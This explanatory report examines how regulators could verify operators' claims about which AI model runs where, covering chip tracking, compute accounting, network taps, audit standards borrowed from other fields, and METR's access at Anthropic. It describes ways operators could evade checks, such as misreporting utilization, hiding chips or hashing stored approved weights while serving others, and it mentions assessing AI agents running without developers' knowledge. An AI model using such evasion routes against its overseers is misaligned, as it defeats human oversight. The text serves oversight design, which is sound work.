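Estimates of the time needed to get location checks ready have fallen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put it at two to four years, while Avellar and Grunewald put it at one. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that delay-based checks backed up by physical inspections were the most feasible approach. It called the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warned that the method's serious shortcomings had received too little attention. Meanwhile, US authorities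 have tried the simpler method of hiding tracking devices in some shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters.

### Does any law require location checks?

As of 9 December 2026, neither US law nor the AI laws of the EU, California, New York or Illinois required location checks on AI chips. This may soon change in the US through the annual defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, the bill's 8 December text includes the Chip Security Act, and Congress is on track to pass the bill within days.

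*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March, though the final wording may differ. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Delay-based checks and periodic on-site audits would both qualify, and the department would choose. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a smuggler could have time to prepare.

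Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations, meaning companies' own statements, as another option in the draft. If Commerce chose that option, it would be relying on a company's own statements to check that company's claims. The March version also covers only chips that go to a foreign country or change hands within one, so the act wouldn't apply to site S if the site were in Texas.

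The chip industry has been inconsistent about whether location checks are possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately assured him the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine, so the evidence for this assurance is Foster's account.

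### Comparing declared work with possible work

Once a regulator knows how many chips there are, she can estimate how much computing they could have done and compare this with what the operator declared. This is compute accounting. If $n$ chips can each do $r$ operations a second, and they achieve a share $u$ of that maximum over $t$ seconds, the total work is

$$C = n\,r\,u\,t.$$

Suppose the operator in the invented statement has 10,000 chips that can each do $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly the speed of an NVIDIA H100. At 40% utilization over 30 days (2,592,000 seconds),

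$$C = 10^4\times 10^{15}\times 0.4\times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 1.04\times 10^{25}.$$

If the operator declares $8\times 10^{24}$ operations, about $2.4\times 10^{24}$ are unexplained. But the size of that gap depends heavily on the utilization figure.

| Utilization | Work the chips did | Unexplained if the operator declares $8\times10^{24}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | $8.0\times10^{24}$ | Almost nothing |
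| 35% | $9.1\times10^{24}$ | $1.1\times10^{24}$ |
| 40% | $10.4\times10^{24}$ | $2.4\times10^{24}$ |
| 45% | $11.7\times10^{24}$ | $3.7\times10^{24}$ |

An error of five percentage points in the utilization figure can halve the gap or increase it by half. An operator hiding undeclared computing could eliminate the gap by reporting 31% utilization or by overstating M's work by 30%. The regulator therefore has to check both the utilization figure and the declared work. It could check the declared work by comparing it with customers' bills or rerunning a sample of the log, for example.

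The chip's speed is another source of error. An H100 can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the regulator needs to know which precision the operator used for each job.

The missing $2.4\times 10^{24}$ operations are a modest amount of computing for training a model but a lot for running one. They are less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, although a gap of that size every month would pass the threshold in the fifth month. Producing a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token could produce about 12 trillion tokens with the missing computing.

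The worst problem is that the sum leaves out any chips missing from the inventory. Suppose the operator has another 2,000 chips at a site it hasn't declared. At 40% utilization, they could do about $2.1\times 10^{24}$ operations in the same month, and the account for site S would not change. The operator could therefore explain every operation on its declared chips and still falsely claim that no other model is in use. To check that the inventory is complete, the regulator needs sales records, electricity data and other sources that the operator doesn't control.

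### Receipts from the chips and taps on the cables

Chips could provide better utilization figures through usage receipts, which are statements each chip would regularly sign recording how much work it had done. If the receipts were accurate to within 1% of the total, the uncertainty in the example would fall from $1.3\times 10^{24}$ operations to about $10^{23}$.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose hardware that could let a regulator check claims about an operator's computing. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out of the chip. The second processor could sign claims about the chip's work, and many such processors could combine their claims into one, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computing. Opening the case would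 erase the signing key. The regulator would see the combined claim but not the operator's code or data.

Nobody had built such a device when Petrie and colleagues wrote. They are confident that some version is feasible but list several unsolved technical problems, and early versions might be less secure. The proposal would also do little about chips that operators already own. Like compute accounting, receipts can't reveal a chip the regulator doesn't know about, because she wouldn't notice that its receipts were missing.

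Another approach is to record what passes through the cables. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Cankaya designed it for an agreement between rival countries such as the United States and China, but it would work in much the same way for a company and a regulator:

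1. Devices called network taps watch the fibre-optic links in and out of a group of servers. They hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself, along with a list of what each part of it was, such as the answer to a particular request.
3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching traffic into an isolated set of computers at its own site.
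4. Those computers, some trusted by the operator and some by the verifier, check the traffic against the hashes and rerun the work.
5. If both sides' computers agree, they release a short result in a format that the parties have settled beforehand.

If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the traffic matches but the rerun gives a different answer, either the operator described the work falsely or something broke.

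The main advantage of a tap over a log is that the operator doesn't decide what goes into the record. If model N ran on the monitored servers and sent its answers to anyone, those answers would cross the tap, and the operator would have to explain them. But the taps record nothing from servers they aren't connected to, and an operator could try to get data out by another route. Cankaya therefore also calls for guards, cameras, inspections, and sensors that detect radio or sound signals from the servers.

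The design is an early working draft. It should need only parts already on sale and would work with existing AI chips, whereas Petrie and colleagues' proposal needs new hardware. Cankaya invites experts to point out mistakes and describes the section on possible attacks as under-developed.

### Models that only employees use

Outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally, and state officials can't check the company's risk summaries. Hardware evidence is more promising, because internal models have to run on chips too.

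A simple total would still miss a lot. In the example, an error of five percentage points in utilization equals $1.3\times 10^{24}$ operations a month, the work of 1,250 of the 10,000 chips. An internal model that used fewer chips than that could go undetected. For a company with a million chips, the same error would equal the work of 125,000.

AI companies also do plenty of legitimate internal work, such as running experiments, testing unfinished models and generating training data, so an operator could attribute nearly any gap to "research". The regulator could ask for a breakdown by model and project, but she would then have to check it. This is why Cankaya argues that totals, such as the computing used to train a model or the split between training and use, aren't enough to catch covert deployment. The taps are meant to identify each piece of work, and one of Cankaya's example rules would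 require approval for every AI system before deployment, including internal-only deployment.

The company might also run its internal model on rented chips, which wouldn't appear in its inventory or on its electricity bill. The cloud provider that owns the chips would know how much capacity it had supplied, and Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing cloud providers' records of that capacity. They rate the method novel and moderately effective. It would give the regulator another source that the operator doesn't control.

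### Cost, secrecy and need

Cankaya thinks governments and companies will accept network taps only if they cost less than 10% of the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1%. If each chip costs $30,000, the taps for the 10,000 chips at site S would have to cost under $30 million, and ideally under $3 million. These are targets, and nobody will know the real cost until someone builds the system. Governments are short of money even for much simpler checks. The administration's budget request would give the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, $450 million in 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think even that wouldn't be enough. They argue that a check can be worth having even if determined smugglers can evade it, provided it makes evasion more expensive. A regulator could also start with sales records and electricity bills, and send inspectors only where the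 figures are inconsistent.

The secrecy objection is hardest to answer for network taps. Chip counts and utilization can reveal a company's plans to its competitors, but a tap has access to all the traffic, including customers' conversations. In Cankaya's design, only hashes leave the site during normal operation, and the operator recalculates them to check that the tap sends nothing else. The safeguard is sensible, but a company would still be right to worry about installing someone else's device on its most sensitive cables before anyone has tried to defeat its security.

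A more basic limitation of location checks is that they don't show what chips are used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a reason to combine location checks with evidence about use, but a regulator checking whether the chips are at site S still needs their location. The article also argues that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale, though CSET's findings suggest that this is too pessimistic.

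Cankaya's full system is probably also unnecessary without a treaty. Much of its complexity comes from assuming that the operator and the verifier are hostile governments, neither of which trusts any chip the other has made. A regulator dealing with a company in her own country can demand invoices, question employees under oath and usually trust commercially made chips. Unannounced inspections and a compute account based on the seller's records would probably let her catch a large hidden deployment at far lower cost. They would be much less likely to catch a small one, and Cankaya's taps would help her find it only if it ran on servers she already knew about.

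## What standard of evidence should a deployment claim meet?

A regulator who doubts an operator's claim about a deployed system could ask for anything from a signed letter to taps on every cable, so she needs a way to decide how much evidence is enough. Four other fields already have ways to check whether what is in use matches what was approved or declared: car emissions, gambling machines, nuclear safeguards and company accounts.

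### Testing cars on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software recognised the laboratory test and fully ran the pollution controls only during it. The EU has since changed where testers measure emissions and who picks the cars. According to JTTRI, a Japanese transport research institute, road tests became part of EU approval in 2017 and compulsory for all new vehicles in September 2019. Rules that took effect a year later let authorities check cars already on the market.

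According to the European Parliament's summary of those rules, each country must run at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there the year before, and never fewer than five. At least 20% of that minimum must cover emissions. A country with 2.8 million new registrations must run at least 70 tests, including at least 14 on emissions. The European Commission also runs tests at its own expense. It selects and pays for vehicles from the manufacturer's production, and can test registered cars if their owners agree. The Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars* puts the maximum fine at €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle, or €3 billion for 100,000 cars.

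Testing cars borrowed from their owners is the most useful of these ideas for AI. A manufacturer can prepare the cars it sends to a laboratory, but it can't prepare a car that a stranger has been driving for two years. An AI regulator could similarly recruit ordinary customers and, with their consent, check exchanges they had with the system before the test was planned.

The comparison with cars fails because an inspector who borrows a car takes the whole system away, whereas a hosted model stays on the operator's machines, and the operator can treat each request differently. A few cars of one type are also good evidence about the rest because they are so similar. Requests to one AI model can vary much more, as the uneven spread of Anthropic's routing error showed.

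### Matching the software in a slot machine

Gambling regulators approve a copy of a game's software and then check that machines on the casino floor contain the same copy. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2016) require most modern machines to confirm that their software consists of "authentic copies of the approved components", and to refuse to run if any component fails. An inspector can also demand a check on the spot. She enters a key $k$ of her own choice, and the machine returns

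$$h = H(k, \text{software}),$$

where $H$ is a hash function that mixes in the key. She then compares $h$ with the value she gets from the approved copy. Like the nonce in attestation, a new key stops a cheat from replaying an old answer. Nevada allows at most 20 minutes for the full check.

A cheat could still keep a copy of the approved software in spare memory and hash that copy while running something else. Nevada therefore requires machines to search their unused storage for unintended programs and to keep the program that extracts the results on a read-only chip. Machines must also record at least their last ten software changes, with the date, component and reason for each.

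Ontario's rules for games that run on a central server are closer to the case of hosted AI. AGCO's *Part E*, from the province's gambling regulator, requires a check before the system starts, at regular intervals while it runs, and whenever the operator or regulator asks. AGCO's *Self-Authentication of Gaming Software on the Server* requires that an independent device or program be able to compare the server's critical software with the approved copy. The South Dakota Administrative Rules (2024) also require a test laboratory to approve the checking method in advance.

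At one gigabyte per second, a computer could hash 400 gigabytes of weights in under seven minutes, so size isn't the main obstacle to applying this approach to AI models. But an AI data center has plenty of room to store the approved weights while running different ones, so a matching hash wouldn't show that the approved weights were answering customers. Attestation is the nearest equivalent to Nevada's read-only chip. The regulator would also need an approved hash to compare with, and none of the four main AI laws creates a register of approved hashes.

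### Looking for what a declaration leaves out

Countries without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency. For about 20 years, the agency's inspectors concentrated on declared sites. In 1991 they uncovered a secret weapons programme in Iraq. The agency's governing board then confirmed that inspectors must verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. Inspectors already had this authority under existing agreements but had hardly used it.

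The agency soon had to use the new approach in North Korea. By early 1993, inspectors' findings didn't match the country's declaration. The discrepancies led the agency to two undeclared sites, which it identified with the help of satellite images from other governments, and it asked for access to sample waste there. An unexplained gap in an AI operator's compute account could similarly lead a regulator to undeclared activity.

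The IAEA draws a weaker conclusion about a country when it has checked only the declared material. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports on the 137 countries that had accepted both the standard agreement and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them, but could conclude this only about declared material in another 61. A 2026 statement from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, also put the number of countries with the stronger conclusion at 75, with 63 still under evaluation. An AI regulator should make the same distinction, because people could easily take "the operator's statement about system M is accurate" to mean "M is the only system the operator runs."

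Hans Blix, who led the IAEA at the time of these reforms, acknowledged that no safeguards system could provide absolute assurance. Under its standard agreements, the agency aims to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of material. A verifier who finds an AI operator's declaration complete should likewise state the smallest hidden deployment they would probably have detected.

Nuclear material is easier to account for than computing, though. Inspectors can weigh uranium again years later, and processing it leaves waste that they can sample. A chip normally keeps no trace of last month's work unless somebody recorded it. It can also run model M in the morning and model N in the afternoon, so even a perfect inventory of chips doesn't show which ones they ran.

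### What auditors do with management's word

Financial auditors have precise rules about how far to rely on a company's own statements. Managers sign a letter confirming, among other things, that they have given the auditor all relevant information and recorded all transactions. Under the UK audit regulator's standard, FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), such statements are necessary but are not "sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own". The Irish regulator's standard, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022), has the same wording. The auditor needs the letter because she can't tell from other evidence whether managers have held something back. Having to sign it may also make managers check more carefully.

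Financial auditors check many of the facts in a company's accounts with outsiders. PCAOB's *AS 2310* (2023), the current rule from the US regulator of auditors, treats evidence from a knowledgeable outside source as generally more reliable than a company's internal records. To check a bank balance, the auditor chooses the account, writes directly to the bank, and receives the reply directly. She must not use an intermediary whose controls the company can override. Auditors don't always follow such rules. The Federal Register (2023) notice about the new standard mentions enforcement cases in which auditors failed to keep control of the process under the previous one.

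PCAOB's advice on wording confirmation requests would also help an AI regulator. It suggests that an auditor may get more reliable evidence by asking a bank to fill in a figure than by asking it to confirm one. A regulator checking the chips at site S should therefore ask the server maker how many it shipped, rather than whether it shipped 10,000. PCAOB also warns that requests people answer only if they disagree provide much less evidence and aren't enough alone. For the same reason, a regulator shouldn't treat a low number of customer complaints as enough evidence that a service is unchanged.

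Checking which model an AI operator runs is harder than checking a company's bank balance, because the bank keeps its own record of the balance, while usually nobody outside the operator has a record of which weights answered a request. Server makers and electricity companies can confirm facts about hardware, and customers can confirm what they asked and what they received. To verify which model answered, the regulator has to arrange for a new record that the operator can't alter alone, such as signed attestations or a log that the operator commits to in advance.

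### Seven criteria

Together, the four fields suggest seven criteria for evidence about a deployment:

1. The evidence identifies the exact system. A finding about M should specify the weights, filter F and the settings the operator is allowed to use.
2. It comes from a source the operator doesn't control, as a bank's reply does in an audit.
3. The operator can't choose or foresee what the inspector will check.
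4. The evidence covers all the relevant traffic and sites, including internal use if the claim does.
5. It is recent enough that the system probably hasn't changed since.
6. The inspector knows how often her method misses a false claim and how often it wrongly flags a true one.
7. A second party can repeat the check. For a closed model, this usually means that the first inspector has to preserve the relevant log entries, random seeds and hashes.

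A claim can identify the exact system and still allow several configurations. It should do so where they are legitimate, because a test against a single reference setting can wrongly flag an honest service. Lu and colleagues tried to avoid such false alarms by tolerating larger differences from the reference, but when the tolerance was wide enough to clear honest services, the test caught only 26.3% of substitutes on average. The operator's statement should therefore list the permitted settings, and the regulator should decide beforehand which of them to accept.

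How recent the evidence must be depends on how often the system changes. Suppose that important changes happen at random, $\lambda$ times a month on average. The chance that a finding still describes the running system after $t$ months is

$$e^{-\lambda t}.$$

With one important change a month, this chance is 79% after a week, 37% after a month and 5% after three months. Ristea and Mavroudis note that auditors who can't tell whether a system has changed must either repeat their work on a fixed schedule or treat every use as possibly uncertified. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding list its assumptions and lapse automatically when one no longer holds. Under that rule, a finding about M would lapse on the day the operator replaced filter F, without anyone having to decide whether the change was important. The regulator would still need a way to learn that F had changed.

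A test's error rates matter because, when false claims are rare, most of the claims it flags may be true. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 deployment claims, of which 50 are false. Her test catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. She will flag about 40 false claims and 48 true ones, so a flagged claim has a 46% chance of being false. If the test wrongly flagged just 0.1% of true claims, that chance would be 98%.

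### Grading an audit by its weakest part

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a related standard for audits of AI agents, systems that plan and use tools with little supervision. They note that official guidance often asks for independence without defining it. A UK toolkit for public-sector AI, published in September 2026, mentions testing by people independent of the project team but doesn't say how independent they should be. Ghanem and Al-Bander instead score an audit from 0 to 3 in three respects.

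| Score | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI tools share with the system | How well the evidence resists tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its own team reviews itself | The same model and setup | It is the system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same company | Some tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different version of the model | The system can't alter the logs, but the operator can |
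| 2 | A separate firm that the operator pays | At most the same cloud provider | Nobody can secretly alter the records after signing them |
| 3 | Someone else appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI component | Secure hardware or a proof also prevents false records at the start |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three scores. A regulator-appointed auditor is independent of the operator, but her audit still gets a 0 if she uses the operator's model and relies on the system's account of itself.

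The auditor's AI tools count because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that a fault fools every reviewer built on the same model, and let $q$ be the probability that a single reviewer misses it otherwise. The chance that the fault escapes $k$ such reviewers is

$$\gamma + (1-\gamma)q^k.$$

If $\gamma$ and $q$ are both 5%, one reviewer misses 9.8% of faults and three miss 5.01%. A thousand would still miss 5%. The part of METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face that relied on a model from the same family as the attackers would score at most 1 for shared AI tools. Any checks that METR's staff repeated by hand would score higher.

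In Ghanem and Al-Bander's worked example, a company's internal team uses a second agent built on the same model family and relies on ordinary logs. The team catches and reports 5.9% of the faults in two categories and none in the other two. An outside firm with different AI tools and attested records catches at least 77.3% in every category. These figures come from a mathematical model rather than an experiment, and Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the inputs themselves. When they varied two of the inputs, the 5.9% figure ranged from 2.0% to 15.7%.

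The lowest score can also mislead. An internal team with different AI tools and attested records gets an overall grade of 1 because it works for the operator. In the example, it still catches at least 51.6% of faults in every category, while an audit that scores 2 in all three respects catches as little as 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this and want auditors to publish all three scores.

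The three scores don't cover all seven criteria. An audit could score 3 on each even if it were two years old or the operator had known every question in advance. Ghanem and Al-Bander address coverage separately by requiring each important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out. They give the example of a company that hashed web pages but read only about the first 8.4 million bytes of each. At least 74 of its readings stopped exactly at that limit. A signed hash of such a reading would be genuine but wouldn't cover the rest of the page.

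For deployment claims, the weakest-link rule makes the most sense where the regulator suspects deception. An operator that can predict every check can cheat despite more frequent checks or better signatures. But if coverage is incomplete, the regulator can still draw a narrower conclusion, as the IAEA does about declared material. If the regulator is worried only about honest mistakes, the operator's own logs may be quite good evidence even though they fail the second criterion. The regulator should therefore publish the result for each criterion instead of combining them into one grade.

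### How strict should the standard be?

The right standard depends on the cost of getting the answer wrong. Let $q$ now be the probability that a claim is false, given the evidence. Let $A$ be the harm from accepting a false claim and $R$ the harm from rejecting a true one. Rejecting the claim does less harm on average when $qA > (1-q)R$, or

$$q > \frac{R}{A+R}.$$

The table uses invented ratios to show how much this threshold can vary.

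| What rests on the claim | Harm from accepting a false claim, compared with rejecting a true one | Reject the claim if it is more likely than this to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Public label | Equal | 50% |
| Licence to run a dangerous system | 19 times as large | 5% |
| Penalty for a false statement | One nineteenth as large | 95% |

A public label, such as a badge confirming that a service runs the model it names, mostly protects customers from paying for something other than what they were promised. Cheap outside tests are a reasonable basis for such a label, provided it states when and how the tests were done. If the tests later turn out to be wrong, the regulator can correct the label.

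A licence should require stricter evidence if the system could badly hurt people without its safeguards. In the example of 1,000 claims, 5% are false before any testing, so an untested claim is at the threshold. A claim that passes the test has a 1.1% chance of being false, and the regulator could accept it. A flagged claim has a 46% chance of being false, which would justify refusing a licence but fall slightly short of justifying the removal of a label and far short of justifying a penalty.

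Before imposing a penalty, the state should have a second party repeat the check with a method that rarely gives false alarms. Running the same test twice may not help much, because an unusual but permitted setting could cause the same false alarm both times. The state would do better to follow an outside test with a different kind of evidence, such as a rerun of the operator's log.

A treaty is the hardest case because both kinds of error could be disastrous. If a government misses a rival's secret deployment, it could fall dangerously behind, while a false accusation could destroy the agreement. Raising or lowering the standard of evidence only reduces one risk by increasing the other, so the parties need better evidence. They also need to be able to repeat each other's checks, since neither will accept the other's word that a check failed.

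Ghanem and Al-Bander also vary their minimum scores with the risk, from 1 in each respect for low-risk systems to 2 for high-risk ones. For safety-critical systems, the minimum is 3 for the auditor's independence and the evidence, and 2 for the AI tools. They call these minimums provisional until someone measures how well such audits work.

### Who should have to prove the claim?

An operator that wants a licence or a label should have to prove its claim. It has the logs and the machines, so it can usually produce the evidence far more easily than anyone else. It can also design its service so that outsiders can check it. If the regulator had to prove the claim false, an operator with poor records would be better off than one with good records.

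The state should have to prove its case before it penalises an operator, as it normally does when it punishes someone. The burden of explaining the evidence can still shift to the operator during an investigation. For example, if inspectors send 100 requests that filter F should block and the service answers 40 of them, the operator should have to explain why from its records. If the law required it to keep those records and it didn't, the regulator should be free to draw an unfavourable conclusion.

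The main objection to putting the burden of proof on operators is that some proofs don't exist yet. A rule that treated claims about every unattested service as false would condemn the main services of all the large developers, including honest ones. Small companies would also struggle to pay for elaborate evidence. The law should therefore demand only evidence that operators can produce, and regulators should label the rest of a claim "unverified" without relaxing the test for "verified", even if nobody can pass it.

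An operator can't prove directly that it has no model N anywhere, so it has to share the work of establishing completeness with the regulator. The operator can list all its chips, including rented ones, and account for the work they did. The regulator then has to look for chips missing from the list. Under nuclear safeguards, countries similarly declare everything and the IAEA looks for signs of omissions.

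### What should a refusal mean?

Auditors already have procedures for when managers refuse a request. According to O'Reilly's *AU 330*, a guide to American audit standards, if managers won't let an auditor write to an outside party, she has to ask why, look for evidence that the reasons are valid, and reconsider the risk that the accounts are wrong. If managers withhold the central statements from their signed letter, the FRC standard requires her to disclaim an opinion, which means reporting that she can't give one, not that the accounts are false.

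The IAEA also distinguishes between failing to verify a claim and finding a breach. The agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found that Iran had broken its obligations by failing to cooperate over undeclared material, and separately that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States did so later that month, and the agency withdrew its inspectors.

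In early June 2026, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited Iran's Bushehr power plant but had no access to the country's other declared facilities. A year earlier, the agency had estimated Iran's enriched uranium at 9,874.9 kilograms, but it could no longer say how much there was or where it was. It did not conclude that Iran had diverted the uranium. Iran argued that normal inspections were not feasible after the attacks. Inspectors should therefore consider the reasons for a refusal before deciding what it implies.

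An AI operator's refusal should likewise leave the claim unverified, and it may also be evidence that the claim is false. The strength of that evidence depends on how often honest operators refuse. Suppose that 5% of operators are lying and 80% of liars would refuse an inspection. If 20% of honest operators would also refuse, to protect their trade secrets, the probability that an operator who refuses is lying is 17%. Now suppose the regulator offers to inspect on site and take nothing away, and only 2% of honest operators still refuse. If liars refuse as often as before, the probability rises to 68%. A regulator who protects trade secrets well can therefore draw stronger conclusions from a refusal.

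The consequences of refusing access should depend on what the operator stands to gain from the claim. An operator that refuses access shouldn't get a label or a licence, whatever its reasons. Where the law requires access, as EU law does, the state can also fine the operator for refusing, but it shouldn't fine it for lying without separate evidence of a lie. Under a treaty, a refusal might be a breach, and the other parties would have to decide whether to suspend their own obligations. A reseller that can't show an inspector its supplier's weights differs from an operator that refuses to show its own, but its claim would be just as unverified.

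### The least evidence that would do

The table applies these standards to the five claims in the invented statement. The middle columns list the minimum evidence that would justify a label or a licence. A penalty would also require a second party to repeat the check with a low, known rate of false alarms. "Feasible" means that the methods exist today, assuming the regulator can get the access those methods require.

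| Claim | Enough for a public label | Enough for a licence | Feasible today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Model M, version of 1 March" | An exact version and list of permitted settings, plus outside tests with known error rates | Attestation of the weights that safety evaluators tested, or an independent rerun of random entries from a committed log | Label: yes for open models; for closed ones, only by comparison with trusted saved answers. Licence: partly, since large developers don't yet offer this for their main services |
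| "with filter F" | Requests that F should block, sent from ordinary accounts at unannounced times | The same tests, plus attestation that covers F or a rerun of random log entries through F | Label: yes, though M itself may refuse some requests. Licence: partly |
| "on 10,000 chips at site S" | The server maker's sales records and the site's electricity data | The same records, plus an unannounced inspection of randomly chosen chips with the machines switched on, and evidence that M runs on them | Label: yes, as a rough check. Licence: yes for the chips; partly for what they run |
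| "runs" (continuity over time) | Outside tests at random times and a dated record of changes | The licence-level checks of M and F at random times, plus a change record that the operator can't secretly edit | Label: yes for open models, partly for closed ones. Licence: partly |
| "no other model of this class is in use" | A definition of the class, an outside count of the operator's chips, and a compute account that states the smallest hidden deployment it could detect | The same, plus checks of utilization and declared work, a search for undeclared sites, and inspections to explain any gaps | Partly for large hidden deployments; no for small ones |

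## Who could do the checking, and what access and powers would they need?

Outsiders don't need the operator's permission to run the tests that would support a public label. The checks that would justify a licence, such as rerunning log entries or inspecting chips, require the operator to give the checker access. At present the checker is usually a private evaluator working under an agreement with the company, so what she can verify depends on what the company lets her see and for how long.

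### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels. An auditor at a higher level sees more of the company's systems and relies less on the company's own claims.

At level 1, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. She queries several versions through the API, reads the model's written reasoning, can switch some filters on and off, and sees a few internal documents. She could find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, or a glaring gap between the company's policies and its documents. She couldn't tell whether staff do what the documents describe, or whether the company runs another system it hasn't mentioned.

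A Level 2 audit takes several months. The auditor gets partial access to the models' inner workings, samples of logs, records of how the company divides its computing, and interviews with staff in several departments. She can catch negligence and cherry-picked test results. This is also the lowest level at which she checks that the model she audited is the one the public uses. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this with statistical signatures, similar to the fingerprints outsiders use. If the model is closed, she has an advantage over outsiders because she can collect reference answers inside the company and compare them with the answers ordinary accounts receive. But the comparison would fail if the company recognised her accounts.

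A Level 3 audit lasts several years and gives auditors full access to every model, continuous automated monitoring, and authority to examine any system or decision. The auditors should catch most concealment, including an undisclosed major training run if the compute accounting is good enough. They could still miss deception if the company tampered with the monitoring equipment.

At level 4, the auditors assume the company will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams use hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs, visit sites at short notice, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. They should be able to find small hidden training runs and systems running without their safeguards. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at this level, which Brundage and colleagues think may be necessary for verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

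The last column of the table applies the levels to the invented statement about model M.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What the audit could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | How M behaved in the tests; the rest is the operator's word |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more | Customers get M with filter F, assuming the operator isn't deceiving the auditor |
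| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | This stays true over time, and the operator has no large undeclared system |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | All five claims, even if the operator is trying to deceive the auditors |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. The level 4 estimate looks low, because Cankaya's upper limit for network taps alone was $30 million at a site the size of S.

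### How the forecasts have fared

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at level 1, and they expected level 2 to become feasible in early to mid-2026. If significant investment began soon, they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027.

Level 2 exists only in part. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let METR read the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models and gave it a wide range of non-public information. That is close to level 2 access, but the assessment covered one month and was about whether AI agents could start running without their developers' knowledge. METR's *Updates* lists eight other assessments of Anthropic's or OpenAI's models and systems between March and November 2026. METR describes none of them as a check on whether the public is getting the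 model METR tested.

Level 3 now looks unlikely by early 2027. It requires accredited auditors, payment from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body that receives unredacted reports, and no current arrangement has all of these. Money is no longer the main obstacle. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Level 4 depends on attestation and compute accounting that the large developers don't yet offer, so meeting the late 2027 date would take very fast progress.

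### METR's staff inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the terms in more detail. The METR team can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues. METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories that the two organizations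 have fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

These terms give METR more freedom than it had in its pilot earlier in the year. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could withdraw from the pilot without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment.

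METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can still withhold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR and Anthropic may have agreed separate terms for this assessment. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's reading of it.

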